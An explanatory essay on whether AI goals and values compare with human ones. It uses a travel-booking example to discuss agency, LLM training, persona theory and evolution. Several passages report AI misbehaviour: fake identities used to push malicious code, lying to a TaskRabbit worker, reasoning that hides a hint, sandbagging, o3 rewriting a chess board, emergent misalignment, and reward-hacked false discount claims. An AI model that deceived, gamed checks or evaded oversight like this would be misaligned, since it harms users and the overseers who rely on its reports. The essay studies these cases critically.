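# Whether an AI's goals and values can be meaningfully compared with those of humans

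## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare human and machine goals, as do researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. The factual questions are whether AI systems have goals in anything like the human sense and how closely those goals resemble human ones. The moral question is whether anything of value would be lost if AI goals came to shape the future in place of human ones.

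The moral part matters even without a sudden machine takeover. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) describes a slower process in which competition pushes people to delegate decisions to AI systems they do not understand, because those who refuse lose to those who delegate. Companies, states and armies stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they consist of humans. If AI agents come to make up most of their staff, these organisations' goals may drift away from human interests.

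In the simplest version of the disagreement, one side observes that humans want to survive and gain resources, expects capable machines to want the same, and concludes that it hardly matters which of them inherits the future. The other side answers that survival and resources are only means, and that what matters is what humans and machines would do with them. Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main shaper of the future.

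Some people reach the first position by thinking about competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests that, in a ruthless enough race, an AI that pursues power directly may beat one that must keep working out how power serves some other end, such as making paperclips. If so, selection would favour much the same goals whatever the developers intended. Others grant that AI goals would be alien and see no harm in it. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines an opponent who pictures a galaxy of beings nothing like humans, absorbed in their own pursuits, and thinks it bigoted to object. Yudkowsky does not object to strange beings as such, but he claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* also accepts strange beings, and would welcome AIs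 that cared about sentient life everywhere, but it doubts that AI development is on course to produce them. So two people can be equally tolerant of alien minds and still disagree, because they differ about what goals an AI will have.

### Agents, goals and utility functions

A nurse called Ana wants to get to her sister's wedding in Lisbon and asks an AI booking agent to arrange the trip. An agent is anything that chooses actions in a way that tends to bring about certain outcomes, so Ana and the AI are both agents. This definition concerns only behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, uses nearly the same definition and does not claim that an AI wants its goals, fears missing them or enjoys reaching them. Some philosophers also require mental states behind the behaviour, and whether an AI could have them is a separate dispute. Agency in the behavioural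 sense also comes in degrees. Levine's examples range from a thermostat, which acts to reach a set temperature, to a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead.

A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) distinguishes a goal from a belief: a belief represents how things are, while a desire represents a target state or ranks possible states. The difference matters for any comparison. Levine imagines a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even when delivering pizza, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. If the booking agent buys Ana a ticket to the wrong city, you can't tell from that one mistake whether its goal differs from hers or it has the same goal and a false belief about airports.

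Ana pursues her sister's company for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. The ticket and the day off work are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help with something else. For the booking agent, a confirmed reservation is the task, and logging in to the airline's website is instrumental to it. Some instrumental goals are not assigned by anyone. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, created several fake identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence, which seems right, but it illustrates the concept well because gaining the maintainer's trust was useful for the task but was not the task itself.

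Values are the criteria an agent uses to rank outcomes and actions, and they persist from one task to the next. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls them "trans-situational goals" that guide a life, a definition that *AI and My Values* (2026) adopts. Ana, for example, will not lie to an airline to get a cheaper fare, on this trip or any other. If the booking agent has values, they must show up as similar consistency across jobs, and an observer can learn very little about them from its goal of getting this particular seat.

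A preference ranks one option above another. Ana may say that she prefers trains (a stated preference) while her last ten bookings were all flights (a revealed one). When an agent's preferences are consistent, a utility function can summarise them by giving each option a number, so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Suppose Ana ranks a direct flight above a flight with one stop, and that above an overnight bus. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0. If she also preferred the bus to the direct flight, her preferences would run in a circle and no numbers would fit.

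Choices between gambles make the numbers more precise. Suppose the direct flight has a utility of 1 and the bus 0. If Ana is indifferent between the one-stop flight for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of the direct flight and a 20% chance of the bus, then *u*(one-stop) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The booking agent, offered the same lotteries, might value the one-stop flight at 0.3, which would be a real difference between the two. But the end points of 0 and 1 were arbitrary for each of them, so the numbers don't show that the direct flight matters as much to the program as it does to Ana, or that it matters to the program at all. Comparing utility functions can show whether two agents rank things alike, but not how much either ranking should count.

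### How developers make a language model

Most current AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers first train to predict text. They start with random settings and feed the network text in tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a word. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). The network assigns some probability *p* to each token that comes next in the text, and training adjusts the settings to reduce the penalty −log *p*. This penalty is about 0.69 when the network gave the token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when it gave 1%. The result is a base model, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, completes text and does not follow instructions. Developers then continue the training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well.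 Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that people choose between answers, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and they then adjust the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), developers now often add synthetic data based on a written constitution or specification for the model, though human feedback remains central and can favour flattery over accuracy. Developers also train agents on tasks, such as repairing software, where an automatic test can mark success.

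The helpful character that replies to Ana is a persona that the network produces in a conversation, and the same network can produce other personas. "The AI's goals" may therefore mean the persona's goals, the network's goals, or just the goal of the current task.

### What an AI could match

Even with Ana's side of the comparison fixed, it is unclear what the booking agent would have to match to share her goals. She typed "cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". An agent that matched her instructions could buy a seat that lands just before midnight, long after the ceremony, while one that matched her intention would get her there in time. An agent that went by her revealed preferences would book the 6 a.m. departure, because she has always booked it before. But many different goals would explain the same record of choices. Ana may like early mornings, or she may be short of money and the early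 flight is cheap.

An agent might instead aim for what she would prefer if she reasoned well and knew the facts, including the strike at her usual airport that she has not heard about. Her interests are different from these preferences, since after a week of night shifts she needs sleep whether or not she would choose it. Her values may also take priority over her interests. If she could get the last affordable seat only by falsely claiming a bereavement discount, doing so might serve her interests, but she would still think it wrong.

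*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) draws a distinction that applies to all of these, between a system whose behaviour conforms to human values and one that shares them. A booking agent that never lies because its developers gave it a rule would conform to the value of honesty. To share that value, it would have to be a moral agent itself, and such an agent might not arrive at human values.

Alignment researchers often do not make these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers in which value alignment was a central concern, selected from 576 that cite four heavily cited alignment papers. Two annotators read each paper against a list of questions and found that 79% neither define nor describe "values". Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable,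 87% use utility maximisation somewhere in their method, and 91% do not specify which group of humans they refer to.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues put the overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, yet the fifteen items in their own table average nearer 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but with a mean kappa (a statistic that discounts agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.22. They agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so that result is best ignored. Agreement was better for the finding about preferences, at 85.5%, but the four starting papers mostly concern training on human feedback, so a sample of papers citing them was likely to feature preferences heavily. I think the broad picture of the field is still accurate, at least for the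 methods behind today's assistants.

When a paper from this literature reports that a model has become better aligned with human values, the evidence is often that a judge, which may have been another LLM, chose the model's answers more often in pairwise comparisons. Smart and colleagues also point to a possible circularity. Some researchers have found that the choices of LLMs increasingly fit a utility function, but developers train these models with methods that assume one, so the fit should not be very surprising.

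### Four senses of "comparable"

People who call human and AI goals comparable may mean that humans and AIs both have goals, that their goals have the same kind of origin, that their goals have similar content, or that their goals deserve similar moral weight. Any of these can be true without the others.

A chess engine and Ana both have goals under the behavioural definition. But programmers gave the engine its goal, which concerns only the board, and nobody thinks that switching the engine off in a winning position wrongs it.

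The origin of an agent's values is some evidence about their content. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, would plausibly have motives to do with food, injury and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake. But the evidence is weak, since Ana and her sister share an evolutionary past and an upbringing and could still disagree about most things that matter to them. Values with different origins may also already have similar content. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, because an AI, unlike an organism, does not produce its own components. Yet it accepts that LLMs can imitate human value judgments very faithfully when given a situation described in text.

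Moral weight is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports the general view that moral status, which means mattering in one's own right, requires consciousness. On that view, a machine without consciousness could have every one of Ana's goals and still have no moral status, because it would feel no disappointment when they failed. A hen has few of Ana's goals but may still matter a good deal. By contrast, *Artificial Persons* (2026), which works within John Rawls's political philosophy, describes an artist who is devoted to the work and indifferent to personal happiness. It argues that this is a perfectly good conception of a life going well, although it makes no reference to experience. The example establishes that a goal need not be about experience, but the artist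 is conscious, so a critic can still insist that moral status requires having experiences.

Similarity of content also depends on whether the goals are final or instrumental. A smuggler on Ana's flight wanted the same ticket she did, but for a different purpose. Bostrom sets out two theses about how far this pattern might extend to AI. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources.

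If both are true, an AI could resemble humans closely in its means but hardly at all in its ends. *Should The Future Be Human?* gives the example of an AI that exists only to make paperclips. It would still study physics to build better paperclip machines, but its goal might not lead it to other human pursuits, perhaps including art and music. Even survival, which both sides of the opening disagreement treat as common ground, may not be the same goal for humans and AIs. Humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, as Bostrom notes, while an AI might protect itself only as long as doing so served another goal.

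## Can an AI have goals in the sense that a person has them?

Ana is hungry and walks to the hospital canteen. Her booking agent is searching for a seat to Lisbon, and a chess program is giving up a knight to force checkmate. All three are agents in the behavioural sense, but Ana also wants to eat, and that desire seems to explain her walk. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, describes beliefs and desires as attitudes to a proposition. Ana can believe, hope or fear that it will rain soon, for example. People use such attitudes to explain and predict one another's behaviour, assuming that others tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a chess program or a booking agent to have a desire in this sense.

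### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought that a system needs very little to have goals, and from 1971 he argued this partly with chess computers. A human opponent could in principle predict the program's next move from the physics of its chips or from its code, but neither is practical during a game. The opponent does far better by assuming that the program wants to win, knows the position and will pick a good move. Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.

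The general form of this view is interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures can qualify and that the view does not require consciousness or intelligence. But the word "well" has to rule out some explanations. Everything a thermostat does can be explained by a switch that closes below 20 degrees, which is a shorter explanation than saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. No explanation that short exists for the booking agent, which may compare fares, notice that a connection is too tight and try another airport.

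The forum post *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* treats the stances as useful labels that people choose to suit the problem at hand. On that reading, whether the booking agent has a goal depends partly on the observer. The comparison with Ana would then be uneven, because she is hungry whether or not anyone finds it useful to think so.

An interpreter also has to choose between different beliefs and desires that fit the same action, as with the ticket to the wrong city. Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the interpretation on which the agent is mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable. By that rule, the booking agent probably shares Ana's aim and has made a mistake about airports. The principle works well between humans, who mostly want similar things, but with an AI it biases the interpreter towards human-like goals before there is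 enough evidence to judge. Davidson thought that a creature without language could not have beliefs, which would exclude the chess program but not obviously the booking agent.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to LLMs through a puzzle about names. They start from the idea that an LLM is like a library or a photocopier, in that its text has meaning only because people gave meaning to the original text. But LLMs produce new names for new things. Suppose the booking agent labels one itinerary "the Sintra option" and keeps using the label, though no human author has used those words for that itinerary. An interpretationist can say that the agent intended the label to refer to that itinerary. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who denies that LLMs have desires must offer an equally powerful explanation of the models' behavior.

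A thought experiment by Ned Block is a problem for any view that attributes desires on the basis of behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up each reply as needed. It would be far too big to build, but it would talk like an intelligent person. On a behaviour-only view, the machine must have whatever desires its replies suggest, even though all it does is search a list. Many philosophers conclude that whether a system has desires depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

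### Goals as inner states that cause action

On a representational account, an agent has a goal when an internal state represents an outcome and makes the agent act to bring it about. Ana clearly has a goal in this sense. If the canteen is closed, she tries the vending machine, and if she remembers the sandwich in her bag, she sits down again. Her desire to eat leads to different actions depending on what she believes.

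A conventional chess engine also has an inner state of roughly this kind. It tries out possible moves and gives each resulting position a score. An engine that looks one reply ahead chooses the move whose lowest score, across all the opponent's possible replies, is highest. If capturing a bishop leads to +3 after a careless reply but −5 after the best one, and a quiet move leads to +0.5 at worst, the engine plays the quiet move. The score represents how good a position is, and it causes the choice. But this is a very rigid sort of desire, because it can't combine with a new belief about anything off the board, such as that the opponent is a child who would enjoy winning.

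The booking agent is harder to classify. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) divides the problem into whether LLMs have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. It considers four families of theories of representation, on which a state may represent something because it carries information about it, because the thing causes the state, because relations among states mirror relations among things, or because a selection process gave the state that function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs satisfy key conditions of all four. They also find some evidence of robust dispositions to act in experiments where LLMs play games, but judge it inconclusive. An LLM might therefore represent flights and airports well and still lack a desire, if what it pursues shifts with the wording of the request.

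Researchers can also look for causes of behaviour inside the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by three Anthropic researchers, reviews experiments with "features", which are patterns of activity in a network that correspond to particular concepts. Some features are active when the network processes text about people being secretive or sycophantic. When researchers inject those features into the network's activity, the assistant becomes secretive or sycophantic. This is good evidence of an inner state that causes behaviour, but weaker evidence of a goal, because secrecy is a way of acting and not an outcome. Nobody has shown in this way that the booking agent has a state that represents Ana's arrival in Lisbon as something to bring about.

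*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common-sense method for identifying a desire in an AI, which is to list the functions that define a belief, a desire and an intention, and to call an inner state a desire if it performs only those of a desire. The paper then argues that ecological worries undermine this method in standard cases, roughly because a state may work differently in an artificial test than in ordinary use.

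The model's written reasoning does not reliably show what drives its behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. If the booking agent writes "the user must arrive before noon", that sentence may drive its search or may just accompany it.

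### Goals and feeling

Some philosophers think that feelings, such as the unpleasantness of hunger and the relief of eating, distinguish a desire from a state that merely steers behaviour. On that view, the chess program almost certainly has no goals, and the booking agent has them only if it is conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether it could be. AI architectures are beginning to resemble those that many consciousness scientists associate with conscious systems, but the humanlike behaviour of AI systems may be mimicry without consciousness. Other philosophers hold that only organisms have goals of their own.

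People have many goals while feeling nothing about them, which is a problem for the view that goals require feeling. Ana still wants to go to her sister's wedding while she is asleep or busy with a patient. A defender can answer that she counts as wanting to go because she would feel something if she thought about the wedding or learned that the flight was full. But then a goal requires only a capacity for feeling, and it is less clear why that capacity should determine whether she has the goal while the capacity is idle.

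Whether the AI feels anything also makes no difference to what an observer can predict. If the booking agent reliably gets people to Lisbon, it will do so with or without an inner life, and any harm it pursues will be the same either way. Consciousness matters more to the moral comparison between AIs and humans.

| What a goal requires | Chess program | Booking agent | Hungry person |
|---|---|---|---|
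| Desires explain its behaviour well | Yes, it wants to win | Yes, if its behaviour is steady enough to interpret | Yes |
| An inner state represents an outcome and causes action | In a rigid form: a score selects the move | Unsettled: good evidence of representations, weaker evidence of stable dispositions to act | Yes |
| Feeling, or a capacity for it | Almost certainly not | Unknown | Yes |

### The case for full attribution

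In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the Whole Hog Thesis, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes as "ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans." They start from what any user can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and they think philosophers should not begin with a theory of mind and check machines against it. They then add that answering a question implies knowing something, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. If an AI booking agent really did suggest an earlier flight, it acted, so it had an intention, and it is then easy to conclude that it wanted something.

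Cappelen and Dever spend much of their argument answering objections. One is that an LLM is just a program for predicting the next word. They call this the "Just an X" fallacy, and one can see why, since a brain is in a similar sense just cells exchanging signals. They also describe "Games of Lacks", in which a critic names something LLMs supposedly lack, such as a body. They reply either that LLMs have it after all or that cognition doesn't require it, often by pointing to the variety of human capacities. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the argument.

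The weak point is the first observation. A wall clock tells Ana the time, and nobody infers that it knows what time it is. Cappelen and Dever insist that ChatGPT literally answers questions, but a sceptic will say that this is what they need to prove. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, rely on a similar link but reason in the opposite direction. They argue that an LLM's outputs could have literal meaning only if it had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have, so its outputs are meaningless. This conclusion is hard to accept if the agent has just written "your flight leaves at 6 a.m." and you catch the flight.

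Perhaps language can be meaningful without an intention behind it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they did not mean. The doctor's words still have a meaning, and a nurse could act on them. A machine's sentences might likewise be meaningful even if it had no intention to say anything, so we would need more than its talk to conclude that it has goals. When the airline rejects Ana's card, a booking agent checks the number and tries again. Such persistence is better evidence of a goal than fluent conversation is.

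### Which thing has the goal?

All of this assumes that "the booking agent" refers to one definite thing. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds questioned that assumption in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which describes a chatbot as a system that plays a character. In their example, a chatbot playing Twenty Questions says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and names the object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. It never had an object in mind, although the character it was playing claimed to. The example fits the chatbots of 2023 better than current agents, which can write private notes before they reply and could commit to an object that way. But it still shows how a character can claim a state of mind that nothing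 in the network corresponds to.

Marks and colleagues develop the idea into a theory of AI assistants. To predict text well, a network has to model the people in it. For example, a base model may have to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To do this well, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. The model learns many characters this way, and later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as we can sensibly say that David wants the job.

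David wants the job only in the story, and no real company will ever hire him. But the Assistant that works for Ana spends her real money. If its goal exists outside fiction, something in the world must have it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reports the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what people talk to when they talk to an LLM: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance, or the thread of one conversation.

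It is awkward to attribute the goal to the model, because the same network may be looking for Ana's cheapest fare while it voices a villain in someone else's story. The hardware is no better, since one machine can serve many users and different machines can handle successive messages from one user. A single thread fits the behaviour more closely. Congdon also describes users who believe that a new being, perhaps called Aura, has emerged over weeks of conversation and has projects of its own. If Aura exists, it exists only in those users' conversations. However, a thread is short-lived. If the booking agent crashes and a new run continues the flight search from its notes, it seems odd to say that one goal ended and an identical one began.

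The Assistant character may also not be the only source of goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other end, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, training may have produced a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though no character lied or wanted to deceive anyone.

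Neural networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character. Some have learned chess from random initial settings, without seeing any human games. But an assistant's training begins with a network that already models human-like agents, and Marks and colleagues expect it to reuse those models. They add that much longer training, or training on tasks very unlike anything humans do, might change that.

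Humans face a milder version of the same puzzle. When Ana is hungry, nobody thinks that one of her neurons wants lunch, and it sounds odd even to say that her brain does. She also plays roles, and is patient with a rude visitor because her job requires it. Similarly, an actor who plays Hamlet wants revenge only on stage. But Ana has one body, and she is still hungry when she leaves the ward and goes home. Her own goals can be told apart from those of a role because they tend to persist when the role changes.

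Marks and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to testing whether an LLM has goals in this sense. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user says they will flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask for a probability calculation about dice, a task the model prefers. On tails, the user would ask for a program to poison a city's water supply. The passage, written in the user's voice, broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue it as the user rather than as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated this with five preferred and five disliked tasks, testing each pair again with heads and tails swapped. The model generally assigned more probability to the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while for the version before assistant training, that probability stayed near 50%.

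The Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own turns in the dialogue. The network may have adopted those preferences itself, or the character's traits may spill over into everything the network writes. Other evidence suggests that the network has little agency apart from the character. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file. A hidden agent with its own plans would presumably have done more than complete the file. Marks and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive.

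### The warning from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI goals is repeating a mistake from early research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many scientists took this for real language. Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what the animal signed and when. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. The Gardners had treated Washoe like their own child, and hardly anyone had asked how often an impressive combination of signs would occur by chance.

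Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not want. They complain that famous results rest on anecdotes. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. They also find weak controls. One study reported that models "strategically underperform" on tests, but the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Another counted unexpected chess moves as attempted hacking, when they might have been bad moves. Even so, Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's claim that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

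Their remaining complaints concern theory and language. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the more alarming one. A model told to recommend one dessert might also waver after learning that another was better. That conflict has the same structure, but nobody would call the model a threat to humanity. The critics also object to calling a model "aware" of tests because it can tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. And they doubt that a model can "pretend", since pretence needs a real identity behind the false one. A convincing performance, such as an actor's portrayal of a gangster, isn't evidence of the performer's real character.

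These complaints concern studies published up to mid-2025, and most of them are fair. Summerfield and colleagues say explicitly that they are not dismissing the possibility of scheming. The actor comparison is less convincing for predicting what an agent will do at work, because a deployed assistant is nearly always in character. Ana's agent is in character when it uses her credit card, so she has little reason to care what the network is like apart from that character.

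The main reply is that some attributions of goals predict behaviour. Marks and colleagues argue that if you know the character Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, you can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. They apply the same reasoning to emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The explanation in terms of character is that someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious. If so, the effect should disappear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because fulfilling that request doesn't suggest malice. When researchers changed the prompts in this way, the broad misalignment did not appear.

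That comparison has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues want, and they praise the original study for testing how far the behaviour spread. It is still not conclusive, because Marks and colleagues mostly explain results that others had already found, and a sceptic could say that the network has only learned which kinds of text occur together. A wrong explanation can also predict behaviour well for a while. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to his questioners' small unconscious cues. The belief that he could add predicted his answers well until someone asked him a question without knowing the answer.

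## Do goals learned in training resemble goals shaped by evolution?

People who believed that the horse Clever Hans could add might have been more sceptical if they had asked how a horse would learn arithmetic. It is also useful to ask how an AI got its goals, because the answer gives some basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations. Humans got their goals from evolution and upbringing, and LLMs got whatever goals they have from training. Both processes favour what scores well, but the scoring works very differently.

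### How each process works

In evolution, copying errors and sexual reproduction produce genetic variants, and a variant that helps its carriers leave more descendants becomes more common, even if the advantage is small. If 1% of a population carries a variant that gives them 5% more surviving offspring than everyone else, and their children all inherit it, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Carriers become the majority after about 95 generations.

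A person's values form later, and genes only partly determine them. Ana was born able to feel hunger, pain and the comfort of being held. She learned from experience what satisfied those drives, and learned much of what she now thinks is right from her parents, friends and colleagues. Her rule against lying to airlines can't be genetic, because airlines are too recent.

Training works directly on the network that will do the acting. For each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how the prediction penalty would change if a given setting were slightly larger, and then moves that setting a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

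new setting = old setting − *η* × slope

Here the slope is the rate at which the penalty rises with the setting, and *η* is a small number that the developers choose. If the slope is 0.5 and *η* is 0.01, the setting falls by 0.005. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of settings at once, and the network gets better at predicting what people write. Later, similar adjustments make it more likely to give answers that people approve of and to complete tasks. Developers then normally freeze the settings. Ana's booking agent may keep notes about her, but nothing she tells it changes the network, whereas her own values could change during the trip.

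Evolution can only change the genes that influence how later brains develop, so it can't correct a particular desire in an existing brain, while training changes the numbers that produced a bad answer. They also start from different places, since a newborn has yet to learn what adults care about, but a base model learns from the writing of adults who already have values. And an organism has to stay alive for a while to reproduce, whereas the penalty for a badly predicted word doesn't depend on whether the network continues to exist.

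### Why a living thing has values

That last difference is central to Francis Heylighen's argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An organism survives only by taking in food, using it to rebuild its parts and getting rid of the waste. If this self-production, which biologists call autopoiesis, stops, the organism dies. A river also depends on a constant flow, but it does nothing to find more water when it dries up, whereas a thirsty animal goes looking and a plant sends its roots deeper. Natural selection eliminated the organisms that failed to do such things. For Heylighen, value begins with the difference between what keeps an organism alive and what threatens it.

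Organisms evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection that correct mistakes before they become fatal. The psychologist Donald Campbell called them vicarious selectors. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Other selectors act earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and imagination lets it avoid the bush altogether. Humans have a vast number of these mechanisms, from immune responses to a sense of fairness, and no part of the brain adds them up into a single utility function. They often conflict. Someone who wants to lose weight may eat whatever there is when very hungry, and remember that goal only when less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful, because a concern that was overridden a moment ago, such as fear, can take over as soon as a twig cracks.

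On his account, an LLM has nothing of the kind. It produces answers for other people, and its goals come from their requests. If a data centre loses power, the staff may restore it, but the model will do nothing. People choose AI products for their usefulness, so he expects flattery to be a more typical fault than a desire to dominate.

An LLM absorbs human values because it learns what people tend to write. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong" or "evil". Human feedback then strengthens such tendencies. The resulting system has roughly human preferences but lacks the drive they originally served.

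This explains well why an LLM would not fear death as an animal does. But human writing is also full of people who want to live, get rich and defeat their rivals. If a model can pick up writers' disapproval of murder by learning to predict text, it could pick up these wishes too, even without a metabolism. Heylighen assumes that authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, and he considers it highly unlikely that the texts would include criminal plans. That is hard to believe given how much crime fiction, history and court reporting is online. His argument does support the narrower claim that neither predicting text nor pleasing users directly rewards a network for surviving. A model could still treat survival as a means to something else, or play a character who wants to survive.

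### Does the frame problem rule out single-minded machines?

Heylighen also uses his account of values against both of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as separable, and he replies that no agent could think effectively without values by which to judge what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. In the real world there isn't even a fixed list of moves. An agent that tried to judge every possible course of action by a single goal would never act.

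The frame problem is the difficulty of working out what can safely be ignored. Heylighen argues that LLMs avoid it because they have learned from human text which next steps are plausible, and plausibility depends partly on human values. If someone asks an LLM to design a paperclip factory, it may investigate new materials, but it will not suggest using human flesh.

His objection to instrumental convergence is similar. Removing obstacles is supposed to help with any goal, but a paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove all of them would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and every living person. It would need a plan for each, and the plans would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. He concludes that such an agent is astronomically unlikely to gain the power that the doom scenarios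 require.

The chess example undermines this argument. Heylighen's arithmetic is correct, but chess programs with the single goal of winning beat every human player. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible games, and decide where to look by estimating how promising each position is. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to make these estimates from the results of games against itself. Heylighen himself describes this general approach, which he calls hill-climbing, and accepts that more computing power greatly improves chess play. So the frame problem rules out an agent that examines everything, but not an approximate planner. The paperclip story doesn't need an agent that examines everything either, just as a burglar can cut an alarm wire without first listing every possible obstacle.

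A defender of the argument can reply that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, whereas an agent in the open world needs a much richer sense of relevance. Today's models get theirs mostly from human text, which makes bizarre plans less likely. But an agent can know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist knows what his victims value. The insecure-code experiment also suggests that a model can be competent without having good values, since the hostile model could still program and hold a conversation. Heylighen could fairly say that the hostile character also came from human text. But human text contains many kinds of character, so learning from it doesn't determine which one a capable model will have.

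The objection is weaker still for agents that developers train by reinforcement on long tasks. Suppose they reward a booking agent only when it books a trip within budget. The agent starts with steps that its earlier training makes plausible, rather than searching every possible sequence of clicks, and the new training strengthens the steps that ended in a booking. After many rounds, the steps it tends to take depend on what has worked as well as on what people write. If false bereavement claims secured cheap seats and nobody checked them, the agent would become more likely to make them. In the chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in most of its games, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model takes only steps that people would endorse.

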